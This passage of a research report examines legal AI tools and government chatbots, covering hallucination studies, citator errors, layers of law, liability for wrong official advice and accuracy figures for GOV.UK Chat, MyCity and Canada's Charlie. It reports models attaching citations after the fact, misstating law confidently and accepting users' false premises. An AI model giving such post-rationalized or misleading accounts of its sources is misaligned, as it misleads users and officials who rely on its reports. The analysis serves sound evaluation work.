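A citator can even hide an error. Magesh and colleagues repeatedly saw Westlaw's tool state a rule from an overruled case without citing the case. They suspect that the tool wrote the statement first, added citations in a second pass and left out any case that the citator had marked with a red flag. If so, the check left the statement in the answer but removed the citation, which was the reader's best clue that the statement was wrong.

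Courts can also change the effect of a statute without changing its words. If a court struck down the age condition in section 5, the text in the corpus might stay the same for months, and a date filter would still treat the condition as valid. *Beyond Probabilistic Similarity* (2026) proposes recording such decisions as dated events that affect particular provisions, and describes this as an open problem for retrieval systems.

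### From passages to an answer

The system now places the selected passages in the prompt with the question, and the model writes an answer. Irrelevant passages can do harm at this point. In *Legal RAG Bench*, Butler and Butler (2026) asked 100 questions about criminal law in the Australian state of Victoria, using 4,876 passages from a manual for judges. They combined three embedding models for search with two language models. The retrieved passages supported 97% of GPT-5.2's answers with the best search and 82% with the worst. For Gemini 3.1 Pro, the figures were 95% and 92%. GPT-5.2 was therefore more likely than Gemini to add unsupported material when the passages did not help.

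An answer can include material from the model's internal knowledge, which may conflict with the retrieved passages. Magesh and colleagues point out that a model may have seen a general rule far more often in training than a special rule that displaces it, and may follow its training instead of the passages. This could explain why Ask Practical Law AI stated the *Casey* test even though it had three articles about the test's overruling, but nobody outside the company can confirm this. In the French experiment, 14 of the 40 answers written with retrieval named sources that the search had not supplied.

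A false assumption in the question causes a different kind of error. Vector search returns the closest passages even when nothing relevant exists. This may be why Lexis+ AI credited the fictional Judge Luther Wilgarten with *Luther v. Locke*, whose title happens to contain his first name. The answer also undermined its own claim by describing the case as an appeal from a decision by a Judge Ellis. Judge Brinkema actually wrote the supposedly notable opinion, and only one decision had cited it, apart from later stages of the same case.

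The large commercial tools often corrected false premises, but other systems do so less reliably. Das, Abualhaija and Bianculli (2026), in *How Much Do Legal RAG Systems Still Hallucinate?*, tested systems on the EU's data protection regulation and Luxembourg's civil code, partly with 142 questions written by a legal expert. On the expert's false-premise questions, the share of answers with at least one unsupported claim ranged from 7% to 55%, depending on the system and the body of law. One question in the researchers' main set was how the regulation requires companies to submit their assessments to a public registry. The regulation has no such requirement, but many systems explained how to comply. Das and colleagues recommend that systems learn to check a question's premises before answering.

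The model can misread relevant passages even when the question is sound. A court decision reports the parties' arguments and the lower court's ruling as well as the court's own conclusion. Westlaw's tool wrongly reported that a court had recognised players' intellectual property in the online game *Second Life*, when the passage described an announcement by the company that ran the game. In a California case, it gave the trial court's finding that a restrictive covenant was unenforceable, but the appeal court had reversed that finding.

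The risk grows when an answer has to combine several sources. When asked about interest on pooled client accounts, the tool attributed the view of a panel of judges to the Ninth Circuit as a whole, even though a larger group of that court's judges had overruled the panel on this point. Both decisions were real, but a correct answer required knowing which one prevailed.

The invented bankruptcy rule shows several of these failures together. Westlaw's tool generated a claim that a paragraph of Rule 4007 of the Federal Rules of Bankruptcy Procedure declares certain filing deadlines jurisdictional, meaning that they limit the court's power to hear a late claim. The rule contains no such paragraph. The statement seems to come from a 1996 bankruptcy decision that the search had retrieved, which a 2004 Supreme Court ruling probably made obsolete.

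### Citations attached afterwards

*Correctness is not Faithfulness in RAG Attributions* (Wallat, Heuss and colleagues, 2024) measures how often a model engages in post-rationalization, which means attaching a source to an answer it has already formed. The paper calls a citation correct if the document supports the statement, and faithful only if the document also influenced the model in writing it.

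Researchers tested Command R+, a model that Cohere trained for retrieval, on general knowledge questions. They then copied a short phrase from the model's answer into a different passage and asked again. If the model relied on the content of its sources, the added phrase should not have changed its citations. But the model cited the altered passage in 57% of cases when the passage was relevant and had not been cited before, and in 12% of cases when it was chosen at random.

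In *Attributable Post-Rationalization in RAG Citations*, Khan and Bhuyan (2026) repeated the test on a much smaller model and added a control that measured how often the model would cite the passage anyway. In one case, the model had correctly named Heath Ledger as the actor who played the Joker and cited an article about him. They then added four words of that answer to the plot summary of a Batman cartoon. The model gave the same answer but cited the cartoon's summary, although the article about Ledger was still in the prompt.

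The model followed the planted words for 9% to 15% of statements on three sets of questions based on Wikipedia, and for 3% on a set based on other web pages. These rates are well below 57%, but the studies used different models, and the original study counted only answers in which the copied phrase reappeared. The control also casts doubt on another of Wallat and colleagues' figures, 55% for passages that the model had already cited for something else, because a model will probably cite such a passage again whether or not anyone has altered it. Khan and Bhuyan also tested three versions of their model that other teams had trained further by rewarding correct answers. None cited its sources measurably more faithfully than the original model.

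Neither study used legal questions, so the rates may not carry over to law. A lawyer can still check whether the cited passage supports the statement. An official who has to explain how a system reached its answer can't rely on the citation, because the model may have found it afterwards to justify the answer.

Checking whether documents support a claim is slow for people and unreliable for programs. Zhao and colleagues' legal experts needed more than an hour per question to judge the documents that three search methods had returned. The researchers also used a language model to mark claims as unsupported by the documents, then examined 25 marked claims from each of two systems. Between 42% and 60% of these were legitimate conclusions or summaries, so a checker that deleted every marked claim would remove many good statements.

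### How much of the error comes from the search?

Butler and Butler conclude that the search largely determines how well a legal retrieval system performs. Their results at first seem to support this strongly.

| Embedding model | Found the key passage | Correct answers, Gemini 3.1 Pro | Correct answers, GPT-5.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kanon 2 Embedder | 86% | 95% | 93% |
| OpenAI Text Embedding 3 Large | 52% | 77% | 76% |
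| Google Gemini Embedding 001 | 53% | 75% | 73% |

Switching the embedding model changed the share of correct answers by about 20 percentage points. Switching the language model changed it by only one or two, which chance could easily explain. But Butler and Butler disclose that they founded the company that makes Kanon 2, and Kanon 2 did slightly worse than general-purpose competitors in Zhao and colleagues' Canadian test. The two language models were also about equally strong, so switching them could not show much about the effect of a weak one.

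The table also shows that a model can answer correctly when the search misses the relevant provision, contrary to a common view that *StrucChunk* states as a rule. With OpenAI's embedding model, the search found the key passage for 52 of the 100 questions, yet more than 75 answers were correct. Other passages must often have contained the same rule, or the model already knew it.

Das and colleagues compared a wider range of language models, pairing four models with two search methods. They found at least one unsupported claim in 8% to 48% of answers, usually only one. Either a weak model or a weak search method can raise this rate. On the civil code, using the same keyword search, the small open model Llama 3 8B made unsupported claims in 46% of its answers, compared with 8% for GPT-5. On the data protection regulation, GPT-5's rate rose from 20% to 36% when the researchers replaced keyword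 search with vector search.

Zhao and colleagues separated the two sources of error more directly by giving the models the decisions that the legal experts had used. With those decisions, 58% to 63% of the claims in the models' answers agreed with the experts' answers, compared with 42% to 49% with decisions from the search. Imperfect search therefore lowered agreement by 14 to 16 points, but even with the right documents, agreement was about 40 points short of 100%. This shortfall can include true statements that the experts left out, so it is not an error rate. When the researchers compared the claims with the supplied documents instead, 20% to 29% lacked support. After manually checking the marked claims, they estimated that between 8% and 29% of all claims were hallucinations.

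Magesh and colleagues compared each hallucinated answer from the commercial tools with the list of documents the tool had retrieved, and identified likely causes. An answer could have more than one cause.

| Contributing cause | Lexis+ AI | Westlaw | Practical Law |
|---|---|---|---|
| Search missed the best sources | 47% | 20% | 34% |
| Source did not apply or was no longer valid | 38% | 23% | 34% |
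| Faulty reasoning | 28% | 61% | 49% |
| Agreement with a mistaken user | 6% | 0% | 3% |

Lexis+ AI's most common errors were in finding sources. Westlaw's tool often found relevant documents but misread them, which helps explain its higher hallucination rate. The researchers had to infer these causes because the tools did not show which parts of the documents the model had received.

### How small failures add up

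A system can have a modest error rate at every step and still give many wrong answers. Suppose, purely for illustration, that the corpus contains the right law for 98% of questions, the search finds it 92% of the time, the model reads it correctly 95% of the time, and it applies it correctly to the person's facts 95% of the time. If failures are independent and any one of them spoils the answer, the share of right answers is

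0.98 × 0.92 × 0.95 × 0.95 ≈ 0.81

Nearly one answer in five is wrong, although no step fails more than 8% of the time. Perfect search alone would raise the share of right answers to 88%, and perfect reading alone would raise it to 86%. If a question needs three separate provisions and the search finds each one 92% of the time, it finds all three only 78% of the time, and the share of right answers falls to 69%.

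Failures are unlikely to be independent, because an unusually worded question about an unusual situation makes both searching and answering harder. If the failures overlap as much as possible, the share of right answers rises to 92%, the rate of the weakest step. If they never overlap, it is 80%. Overlap therefore improves the average but concentrates the errors on people with difficult cases. A team can avoid assuming independence by measuring each step only on questions that passed the earlier steps, then multiplying the rates. The calculation also ignores answers that are correct despite a failed step, such as those in Butler and Butler's test for which the search had missed the key passage.

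Declining to answer when a search fails can replace wrong answers with missing ones. In the example with independent failures, a system that detected every failed search would decline to answer 8% of questions. Wrong answers would fall from 19% of all questions to 11%, and the number of right answers would stay the same.

Real systems cannot recognise a failed search so easily, because some passage always scores highest. Khan and Bhuyan told their four models to say "I don't know" when the passages were insufficient. All four received the same passages, but one declined 15% of the questions and another 52%. *Trustworthy Legal Reasoning*, a survey by Han, Kou and colleagues (2026), recommends that systems refuse more readily where mistakes would have serious consequences. It also advises distinguishing gaps in a system's knowledge, which call for another search, from ambiguity in the question,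 which the user needs to resolve. The system would have to ask Mira for her partner's income, because no document in the corpus contains it.

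## Does an official collection of texts contain the law?

The tests described so far compare a system's answers with texts that the researchers accept as the law, and a government that builds a chatbot similarly treats its own official collection as the law. But the law reaches citizens through several layers of text, which can conflict on the same question.

A legislature passes the enacted text. Editors then work later amendments into the original wording to produce a consolidated text. Courts settle what disputed words mean, usually without changing the wording. Agencies write guidance that explains the rules to the public. Most people read only the guidance, which has the least legal authority of the four.

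### One deduction in four layers

A car salesperson who hopes to become a manager at the dealership wants to take an MBA and asks whether the tuition is tax deductible. The example comes from *Automated Agencies* (Blank and Osofsky, 2023), a study by two American law professors of the automated tools that US agencies use to explain the law.

Section 162 of the US tax code allows a deduction for the "ordinary and necessary" expenses of a trade or business, and working as an employee counts as one. The section has no specific rule on degrees. Treasury regulations exclude the cost of education that a person needs to meet the minimum requirements of their present job, or that qualifies them for a new one. The Tax Court has applied these tests to MBA students, refusing the deduction in *Schneider* (1983) and *Link* (1988) but allowing it in *Sherman* (1977) and *Allemeier* (2005).

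In 2017, the Tax Cuts and Jobs Act took the deduction away from most employees by adding a subsection to section 67, which limits a whole class of deductions. The Act left the relevant words of section 162 unchanged, so a search that returns the current section 162 finds wording that is in force but leads to the wrong answer. The change was due to expire at the end of 2025, but Congress made it permanent in July of that year. An assistant still using a copy of the code from that spring could have told an employee that the deduction would return in 2026.

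The Internal Revenue Service (IRS), the US tax authority, has an online Interactive Tax Assistant that takes users through a series of fixed questions. When Blank and Osofsky answered as the salesperson would, they got the result that the expenses were deductible. In *Exceptional Cases*, an essay on the book that grew out of their work, Cauble (2025) points to a note further down in the tool's answer that employees can no longer deduct such expenses. Blank and Osofsky treat the deduction as an unsettled question, but the note settles it for employees.

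| Layer | What it contains | Answer for the salesperson |
|---|---|---|
| Enacted text | Ordinary and necessary business expenses are deductible | Possibly |
| Court decisions | Some MBA students won and others lost | Depends on the facts |
| Consolidated text | Most employees have lost the deduction | No |
| Agency guidance | "Deductible", with a later note about employees | Yes, until the user reaches the note |

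### How current is the consolidated text?

New acts are meant to appear on legislation.gov.uk, Britain's official statute database, within 24 hours of the printed version. Adding their amendments to older acts takes longer. According to the National Archives' *Frequently Asked Questions*, as of June 2026 the editors keep all acts up to date, by which they mean that they aim to add an amendment within three months of its taking effect and usually do so much faster. They do the same for regulations made since 2014, but have updated only a selection of older ones, mainly on benefits and pensions, the environment, and the implementation of EU law.

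A notice above each provision lists amendments that the editors have not yet added. But preparing the list typically takes four to eight weeks after new legislation arrives, and until then a reader may see neither the new wording nor a warning. Many acts take effect only months after they pass, so there is time to prepare the notice, and the gap matters mainly for urgent changes.

The people who build an AI system can also lose the notice. According to *Limitations*, a page for developers who download the database, the files store outstanding amendments separately from the text of the law. A system that indexes only the text would leave them out. The same page calls the legislation "somewhat out of date", but that wording seems to be old and conflicts with the help page.

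Some amendments never appear in the text. The *Legislation.gov.uk data reuse documentation* defines a non-textual amendment as one that changes a provision's meaning, scope or application but gives editors no authority to alter its words. In the invented example of the Heating Grant Act, a later act might extend section 5 to foster carers of children under seven. Section 5 would still read "a child under five", so an assistant that quoted it would turn away a foster carer with a six-year-old.

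The database may also contain provisions that are not yet in force, because parliament often passes an act and leaves a minister to decide when it begins. The database marks these provisions as "prospective", but a search by similarity may still rank them first. Transitional rules can also keep the old law in force for some people. Suppose parliament lowers the section 5 limit to €1,550 in January but lets households that already receive the grant keep the old limit until their award ends. That exception may appear only in the amending act. The consolidated section 5 would then give the right limit for Mira, who applies in February, but the wrong one for a neighbour who has had the grant since autumn.

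### What guidance leaves out

A government chatbot may not use legislation at all. GOV.UK Chat, for example, answers from guidance pages. Wellway's *AI chatbot for government queries* says the chatbot does not draw on the manuals of HM Revenue and Customs (HMRC), the British tax authority, which contain HMRC's own interpretation of the law. *Finding tax information on GOV.UK*, by LITRG, a group that campaigns for taxpayers on low incomes, warns that the website's guidance is sometimes over-simplified or inaccurate and that officials sometimes change it "silently". Neither the guidance nor the manuals necessarily state the law definitively.

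Blank and Osofsky studied how such guidance affects automated answers by reviewing the tools of all US federal agencies and holding ten interviews with officials in autumn 2021. Agency staff had approved every question and response in the interviewed officials' tools in advance, so the tools could not invent a rule. If an answer departed from the law, it was because of what officials had written or how the tool matched it to the user's situation.

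Blank and Osofsky (2025), in *Simplexity*, call the underlying practice "simplexity", which they define as presenting the law in clear and simple terms without pointing out its complexity or changing the law to reduce that complexity.

One of their examples concerns a swimmer whose university scholarship depends on her staying fit to compete and may require her to help with fundraising. Her parents use the tax assistant and must answer what portion of the scholarship was payment for services she had to perform. They choose "All", and the tool classifies the scholarship as taxable. But in a 1977 ruling, the IRS treated an athletic scholarship as tax-free as long as the university does not cancel it when the student cannot take part, for instance because of an injury. The tool has no question about cancellation, so the family may pay tax it does not owe. Cauble adds that the question about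 services sounds like everyday language but requires a legal judgment, so the parents must do the hardest step themselves.

An answer can also be true but too narrow. Emma, the virtual assistant of the US immigration service, matches typed questions to prepared answers. A permanent resident who asked about leaving the country for eight months learned that trips of less than a year usually do not affect permanent resident status. But an absence of more than six months can interrupt the continuous residence she needs to become a citizen. That warning was on another page of the agency's website, several steps away. A lawyer would probably have asked whether she planned to apply for citizenship.

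### The case for simple guidance

The officials had good reasons for keeping answers short. In usability tests, people read an answer and then asked a question that it had already covered. Users also complained about long answers. The federal Plain Writing Act requires agencies to write clearly and concisely. The IRS first built its assistant for its telephone staff, who had been giving callers inconsistent answers from printed publications. It concluded that the tool made them faster, more accurate and more consistent. Without such guidance, most people would have to interpret the tax code themselves or pay someone to do it. Professionals use it too. Of the 143 tax preparers Cauble surveyed, 82% typically consulted IRS publications alongside other sources.

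Another of Cauble's surveys tested whether fuller guidance helps people without tax expertise. In one scenario, a man with breathing difficulties leaves a city filled with wildfire smoke on his doctor's advice and wants to deduct the travel costs. Of 176 people who read an extract from an IRS publication, 77% concluded that he could not, compared with 53% of the 174 who worked through the online assistant's questions. The publication warns that a doctor's advice does not make a trip for general health deductible, but the assistant shows a similar warning only to users who answered "yes" to an earlier question.

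The law on this man's trip is uncertain, so the survey cannot show which group was right about him. Across all four scenarios, the two groups reached significantly different conclusions, but neither format was always better. Extra detail helped when it applied to the person's situation and could mislead when it did not. Filling a chatbot's answers with statutory exceptions would therefore not reliably improve people's understanding.

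Agencies can still note in a short answer that the law is unsettled or has exceptions. Blank and Osofsky recommend that they do so, put effective dates on their answers and keep a public archive of changes. At the time of the study, no federal agency had such an archive for its automated tools.

### Who bears the loss when official advice is wrong?

A person who follows wrong official advice usually bears the loss. In *OPM v. Richmond* (1990), the leading US case, Richmond, a retired Navy welder with a disability pension, wanted to work more hours as a school bus driver. He asked Navy personnel staff how much he could earn. They told him that he would lose the pension only if he exceeded the limit two years in a row, and gave him an official document with the same rule. But Congress had shortened the period to one year in 1982. Richmond exceeded the limit and lost six months of his pension,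 nearly $4,000. The Supreme Court refused to restore it because the Constitution allows payments from the Treasury only as Congress has authorised, so an official's mistake could not entitle him to money that the statute denied.

Users of the IRS assistant are in a similar position. If the salesperson claims the deduction and the IRS audits the return, the salesperson will owe the tax with interest and perhaps a penalty. Blank and Osofsky note that automated guidance is not among the authorities taxpayers can use to show a "reasonable basis" for a claim. Cauble argues that the IRS should at least consider reliance on such guidance when deciding whether someone acted in good faith, but doubts that agencies could honour every favourable mistake, since some people would then pay less tax than the law requires.

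English law starts from much the same position but recognises an exception, called legitimate expectation, under which a court may hold a public body to what it led someone to expect. Practical Law's *Taxation and protection for legitimate expectation* (2014) begins with *ex parte MFK* (1990), which held that taxpayers can ordinarily expect only to be taxed according to statute. Anyone seeking to rely on a "wrong view of the law" must show that the authority's conduct justified it.

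HMRC's *ADML1300*, a page from its staff manual, sets six conditions that must be met for HMRC to be bound by its own incorrect advice. The taxpayer must have asked for fully considered advice and explained its purpose, supplied all the relevant information, received a clear and unqualified answer, and acted on it. The taxpayer must also face real loss if HMRC applies the statute, and applying it must be so unfair that it amounts to an abuse of power.

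These conditions apply to advice on an individual case. Taxpayers who relied on published guidance have had mixed results. In *Vacation Rentals* (2018), a company succeeded in holding HMRC to a clear public statement. Another company, Aozora, failed in the Court of Appeal to hold HMRC to a mistaken passage in a manual. After that ruling, a tax specialist at the law firm Pinsent Masons said such claims would remain "very difficult in practice". They usually require judicial review in the High Court, which is generally expensive, according to an article on the legal news site Mondaq. Taxpayers have a better chance of escaping a penalty. Tax Adviser describes the case of Mark Beardwood, who had to go to a tribunal to clear himself after HMRC penalised him for relying on incorrect official guidance.

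GOV.UK Chat's terms make HMRC's conditions very hard to meet. Under the terms that DSIT published in October 2025, users accept responsibility for checking that the answers are accurate. The general terms in Government Digital Service's *GOV.UK app* also apply. They do not guarantee that the information is current, accurate or complete, they state that the app does not publish advice, and they exclude most liability. A user would therefore find it difficult to prove that they had sought fully considered advice by using the service. The consumer organisation Which? likewise thinks a chatbot error is unlikely to overturn a fine. It adds that the app saves conversations for only 90 days, which may be too short for a later dispute over a tax return. LITRG's *The new GOV.UK chatbot* (2026) recommends taking screenshots.

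No court appears to have ruled yet on whether citizens can rely on a government chatbot. In 2024, a Canadian tribunal held Air Canada to its chatbot's false statement about a discount. GZERO Media reported that the tribunal considered the airline responsible for all the information on its website, whether it came from a static page or a chatbot. A judge could apply the same reasoning to an agency's website, but in the United States *Richmond* would still prevent the court from ordering a payment that no statute authorises.

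### Which questions are most exposed

Richmond received an accurate copy of an outdated document. A chatbot with the same document in its corpus could quote and cite it perfectly and still cause the same loss.

The danger is small when a single rule applies to nearly everyone and the agency watches it closely. Blank and Osofsky found the tax assistant accurate on filing deadlines, including the extended pandemic deadline in 2020. The danger is greater when the law has just changed or is about to, when transitional rules protect existing claimants, when the answer depends on court decisions, or when the person falls under an exception that the guidance omits. Errors are especially hard to detect when a chatbot tells an eligible person that she does not qualify. She may never apply, and the agency then makes no decision that she could appeal.

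An agency could add statutes, amending acts and judgments to the corpus. The system would then have to determine which text prevails when texts conflict, and the agency would have to accept that the chatbot's answers would sometimes contradict the agency's website.

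## How accurate are government chatbots built on official content?

In the British government's own tests, GOV.UK Chat reached 90% accuracy and answered 88% of the questions within its scope. Canada's government reports 96.7% accuracy for a similar service. Outsiders have mostly tested such chatbots with only a few questions, but they have found answers that could cost a citizen money or lead a business to break the law.

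Many people would otherwise call a telephone helpline, which can be less accurate. When Canadian auditors phoned the country's tax agency in 2025 with general questions about individual taxes, staff answered accurately 17% of the time. A chatbot that is wrong one time in ten could be an improvement, depending on which questions it gets wrong and whether users can tell.

### How GOV.UK Chat produces an answer

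GOV.UK Chat uses only the guidance on GOV.UK, some 80,000 pages according to the Government Digital Service's launch announcement, *Answers in seconds, 24/7* (2026). *Developing GOV.UK Chat* (2026), also by the Service, says the system filters these pages by their metadata before anyone asks a question, favouring authoritative and up-to-date ones and leaving out any that contain personal information. The system then splits each page into sections and keeps the headings above them, so a passage about an income limit can still carry the name of the benefit it belongs to.

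A language model identifies what the user wants, a step the team calls question routing. It may recognise a greeting, a request for advice or a question that the guidance can answer, and picks a response strategy from a fixed set. If the question is ambiguous, the chatbot can ask the user to clarify it. A separate check blocks inappropriate requests before the model writes an answer.

For an ordinary question, the system searches for passages with a similar meaning and then adjusts their ranking by document type. The team reviewed every type of document on GOV.UK to set these adjustments, so that a current guide can outrank an older page with similar wording. One of Anthropic's Claude models then writes the answer, with instructions to rely only on the guidance. If the guidance covers only part of the question, the user gets a partial answer. The answer goes through another check before the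 user sees it.

The team presents both checks as safety measures. According to the Government Digital Service's *5 things we learned testing GOV.UK Chat, an AI assistant for government* (2026), pilot users tried 508 times to trick the chatbot into an inappropriate or harmful response, and the safeguards stopped every attempt. Neither account describes a step that compares each statement in an answer with the guidance. If the model misreads the right page but its answer is polite and appears harmless, the checks may well let it through.

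### What the 90% counts

Most of the evidence comes from two public pilots. In the first, 10,136 people asked a web version of the chatbot 23,838 questions. In the second, 641 people asked 2,670 questions in the GOV.UK app over four weeks. Accuracy rose from 76% in the earliest benchmark to 90% across all topics, which the Government Digital Service credits to its data scientists and to better language models. In that earliest benchmark, about one answer in four failed even though the chatbot already had the official guidance to work from.

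Subject experts from the service and other departments graded the answers alongside automated tools, including language models. In the web pilot, staff scored 1,084 question-and-answer pairs by hand, and in the app pilot the team reviewed the answers to 1,338 in-scope questions. The team has not published the questions or said how many of the grades behind the 90% came from people.

The assessors rate an answer as accurate only if it meets all the standards of published GOV.UK content. Many of the failures were answers that covered only part of a question. On completeness, the test is stricter than the one Magesh and colleagues used for commercial legal tools, which counted true but partial answers as correct. The assessors verify facts against GOV.UK, so the 90% measures whether answers are faithful to that source. If a guidance page omits an exception in the statute, an answer that omits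 it too could still pass.

The accuracy figure also needs the answer rate beside it. If 90% is the share of answers that are accurate, the share of in-scope questions that get an accurate answer is

0.88 × 0.90 ≈ 0.79

Out of 1,000 questions that the guidance covers, 792 would get an accurate answer, 88 would get a wrong or incomplete one, and 120 would get none.

The Government Digital Service does not state what the 90% is a share of, but its two figures suggest it is a share of answered questions. If it were a share of all in-scope questions, and unanswered questions did not count as accurate, it could not exceed the 88% answer rate. The 79% is still an estimate, which could be off if the two figures come from different sets of questions or if assessors gave credit for justified refusals.

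Users' opinions are weak evidence of accuracy. In a follow-up survey of app users, 73% found the chatbot useful and 64% were satisfied, but the team lists only 45 survey responses for the app pilot, and someone who believes a wrong answer will probably be satisfied with it. The service also reports that GOV.UK Chat scores higher on government-related questions than widely used consumer AI assistants, but it gives no figures for those assistants. The comparison may also favour GOV.UK Chat because it is based on the standards of GOV.UK content, which is the only content the chatbot uses.

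### A house, a pension and a fact nobody asked for

In May 2026, LITRG asked the chatbot a series of common tax questions. Some answers were good. One question was whether a user with £5,000 in bank interest had to file a tax return. The chatbot correctly replied that the threshold for savings income was £10,000, that other circumstances could still require a return, and that the tax office also collects tax in other ways.

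When asked about giving a house to a sister, the chatbot wrongly said that no capital gains tax would arise. British tax law generally treats a gift as a sale at market value. Someone who bought a house to let for £150,000 and gives it away when it is worth £250,000 has therefore made a gain of £100,000 for tax purposes, and may owe tax on it despite receiving nothing. The test does not show whether the search missed the rule or the model misread it. Either way, the answer would have given the user no reason to check further before signing over the house.

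In the other failure, the chatbot had the right rule. The winter fuel payment helps older people with heating costs, and recipients with a total taxable income above £35,000 have to pay it back. LITRG asked whether someone with a pension of £33,000 had to return the payment. The chatbot answered "No, you do not need to give back your winter fuel payment," then suggested checking whether the user's income was over the threshold and linked to the correct guidance.

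A pension is only part of a person's income. If x stands for all other taxable income, the user has to repay when

33,000 + x > 35,000

which means when x is more than £2,000. A little rent or some savings interest could be enough. Without knowing x, the chatbot could have given a conditional answer or asked about other income, but it had no basis for a plain "no".

A definite answer is justified only if it would stay the same for every realistic value of the facts the user left out. If the pension had been £36,000, the chatbot could safely have said "yes", because any further income would only raise the total. At £33,000, the answer depends on the missing fact. As with Mira's household income, a rule engine would derive the same wrong "no" if the language model entered the pension as the total income.

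The clarifying questions that the Government Digital Service has added may not solve this. The team introduced them for ambiguous questions, and this one is clear. To detect the missing fact, the model has to compare the rule's conditions with the facts in the message. The user then has to reply, and in a Canadian trial described below, some users apparently never scrolled down far enough to see the system's question.

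The answer also fits poorly with the launch announcement's statement that GOV.UK Chat "does not attempt to provide advice". The user asked about their own payment, and the chatbot applied the rule to them. Someone who reads only the answer's first line will take it as advice.

LITRG concluded that the chatbot was less accurate on tax than the official figure of 90%, but acknowledged that its sample was much smaller and covered only tax. Both findings can be true, because tax questions may be harder than average and LITRG checked the answers against the tax rules as they apply to a person, while the government's assessors checked them against the published guidance. An assessor could have passed the pension answer, since it mentioned the threshold and linked to the right page.

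### New York's MyCity chatbot

New York City launched a chatbot for business owners in October 2023 as part of MyCity, an overhaul of its digital services. The city promised "trusted information from more than 2,000 NYC Business web pages". In March 2024, journalists from two non-profit newsrooms, The Markup and THE CITY, asked it questions a small business owner might ask. The Markup's *Malfunctioning NYC AI Chatbot Still Active* reports that the bot said employers could take a cut of their workers' tips, shops could refuse cash, and landlords could turn away tenants who pay with housing vouchers. All three answers were wrong, apart from rare exceptions for landlords. The city had required businesses to accept cash since 2020. The bot also got the minimum wage wrong.

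The chatbot's answers were also inconsistent. A tenants' lawyer asked whether New Yorkers can withhold rent if the landlord doesn't make repairs, and the bot said no. The journalists then asked the same question twice in the same words, and both replies were very different from the one the lawyer got. They suspected that the city was changing the system at the time. A business owner who relied on one of these answers could not have known that a neighbour got another. Someone is more likely to notice a mistake on a web page, because every reader sees the same text.

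The journalists chose their questions to probe the bot, so their results don't give an overall error rate. They also could not see which passages the bot had retrieved, so they could not tell whether the false answers came from gaps in the 2,000 pages, a poor search, or the model's internal knowledge. The bot also ran on models that are now more than two years old. MyCity is therefore weak evidence about current systems, but it shows that a chatbot can make basic errors about the law even when users are promised trusted sources.

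The city responded by putting a stronger warning on the chatbot's page, telling users not to treat the responses "as legal or professional advice". But when The Markup asked the bot whether it was suitable for professional business advice, it said yes, so it evidently did not draw on the warning.

The city later improved some answers and seemed to narrow the range of questions the bot would answer. In early 2026 the new mayor, Zohran Mamdani, called the bot "functionally unusable" and put its cost at about half a million dollars. According to The Markup's *Mamdani to kill the NYC AI chatbot* (2026), the city had taken it offline by 4 February.

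### Canada's Charlie and the people on the phone

The Canada Revenue Agency (CRA), which collects taxes and pays some benefits, put a chatbot called Charlie on its website in 2020. Charlie answered from prewritten scripts and did not generate text, as the local news site Barrie 360 explained. People asked it more than 18 million questions over nearly six years, according to Unpublished's *The CRA spent $18M on 'Charlie,' a new tax information chatbot* (2025), which republished a National Post story.

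*Canada Revenue Agency Contact Centres* (2025), the Office of the Auditor General of Canada's audit of the agency's telephone helplines, also reports a test of the agency's chatbot, Charlie. The auditors asked six questions, two each on individual taxes, benefits and business taxes. Charlie answered two of the six accurately, while other AI tools publicly available online answered five.

Six questions are too few to measure accuracy well. A tool that is right half the time would get two or fewer correct in about a third of such tests. Even the gap between two and five is not conclusive, because two equally good tools would differ by that much roughly a quarter of the time by chance. The agency's own testers had once measured Charlie's accuracy at 70%, using questions the agency has not published.

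Charlie probably failed because its content was too narrow. *Evidence of meeting #10 for Public Accounts in the 45th Parliament*, on openparliament.ca, records Auditor General Karen Hogan telling the committee that the agency had given Charlie only general information on personal income tax, so it struggled with business questions. The audit does not identify the two questions that Charlie got right. If they were the two on individual taxes, Charlie may have answered everything its scripts covered. It could not invent a tax rule, because people had written every answer, but a general AI tool was more useful for questions outside the scripts.

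The auditors tested the human agents far more thoroughly. Between February and May 2025 they made 167 calls asking general questions about tax and benefits. They also assessed a representative sample of 153 recorded calls from the public, which included both general questions and questions about callers' own accounts.

| Share of accurate answers by human agents | Auditors' calls, general questions | Recorded calls, general questions | Recorded calls, questions about an account |
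|---|---|---|---|
| Individual taxes | 17% | 50% | 93% |
| Benefits | 56% | 89% | 98% |
| Business taxes | 54% | 80% | 71% |

The widely reported 17% is the lowest figure in the table. It comes from the auditors' questions, which were probably harder than those of ordinary callers. Agents did much better when real callers asked about their own tax or benefit accounts. This may be partly because agents could look up the facts instead of relying on what callers mentioned, which GOV.UK Chat could not do in the case of the £33,000 pension. Many of these questions were also simpler, such as how to get past an error code or whether an application had arrived.

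Hogan said that Charlie was "a little more accurate" than agents were on personal tax questions, according to the radio station CJME. This compares Charlie's score on three subjects with the agents' score on their worst one. If the three subjects count equally, the agents were right about 42% of the time in the auditors' calls, slightly better than Charlie's two out of six.

The agents' answers were also often incomplete. When auditors called about benefits, 56% of the answers were accurate but only 33% were complete. The agents often did not ask about missing facts or mention exceptions, although people can do both. The audit suggests this was partly because accuracy and completeness together made up 9% of an agent's performance score, while keeping calls short and sticking to the schedule made up 45%.

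In the year to March 2025, callers who chose to speak to an agent waited 31 minutes on average, and the phone system sent 8.6 million calls to automated services without offering an agent. GOV.UK Chat answers in about 11 seconds. Many people who use a chatbot would otherwise have received no advice, which is a fair argument for offering one, provided it doesn't lead them to give up a benefit or miss a payment.

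### Canada's generative chatbots

When the audit appeared, the CRA was already testing a chatbot that uses a language model. This trial version answered 1.5 million questions from April to August 2025, according to the CRA's briefing notes for the parliamentary hearing, *Standing Committee on Public Accounts (PACP)* (2025). It drew on about 6,000 of the agency's web pages, and the agency planned to raise that to more than 18,000, including material for businesses. The expansion would close the kind of gap that Hogan had blamed for Charlie's failures. The CRA's *100-day Service Improvement Plan* dates the expansion to 7 November.

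The expanded version of Charlie, the Canada Revenue Agency's chatbot, scored about 90% in tests before its release, according to iPhone in Canada's *Auditor General Slams Ottawa's $18 Million CRA Chatbot 'Charlie'* (2025), but the agency could not confirm its accuracy in real use. During the 2026 tax season, it handled 657,000 questions in 445,000 conversations. The agency's *Canadians experience improved service delivery and responsiveness from the CRA* (2026) describes these as questions to which users found their own answers, but the figure presumably includes questions that the chatbot answered incorrectly.

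Better evidence comes from another Canadian project, AI Answers, which covers the whole federal government. When a user asks a question, the system searches government websites and downloads the relevant pages, so it does not rely on stored copies that may be out of date. The Canada.ca Experience Office (2025) ran three trials of the system using OpenAI's GPT-4.1.

| | June–July 2025 | October–November 2025 | December 2025–January 2026 |
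|---|---|---|---|
| Questions | 1,763 | 2,866 | 3,222 |
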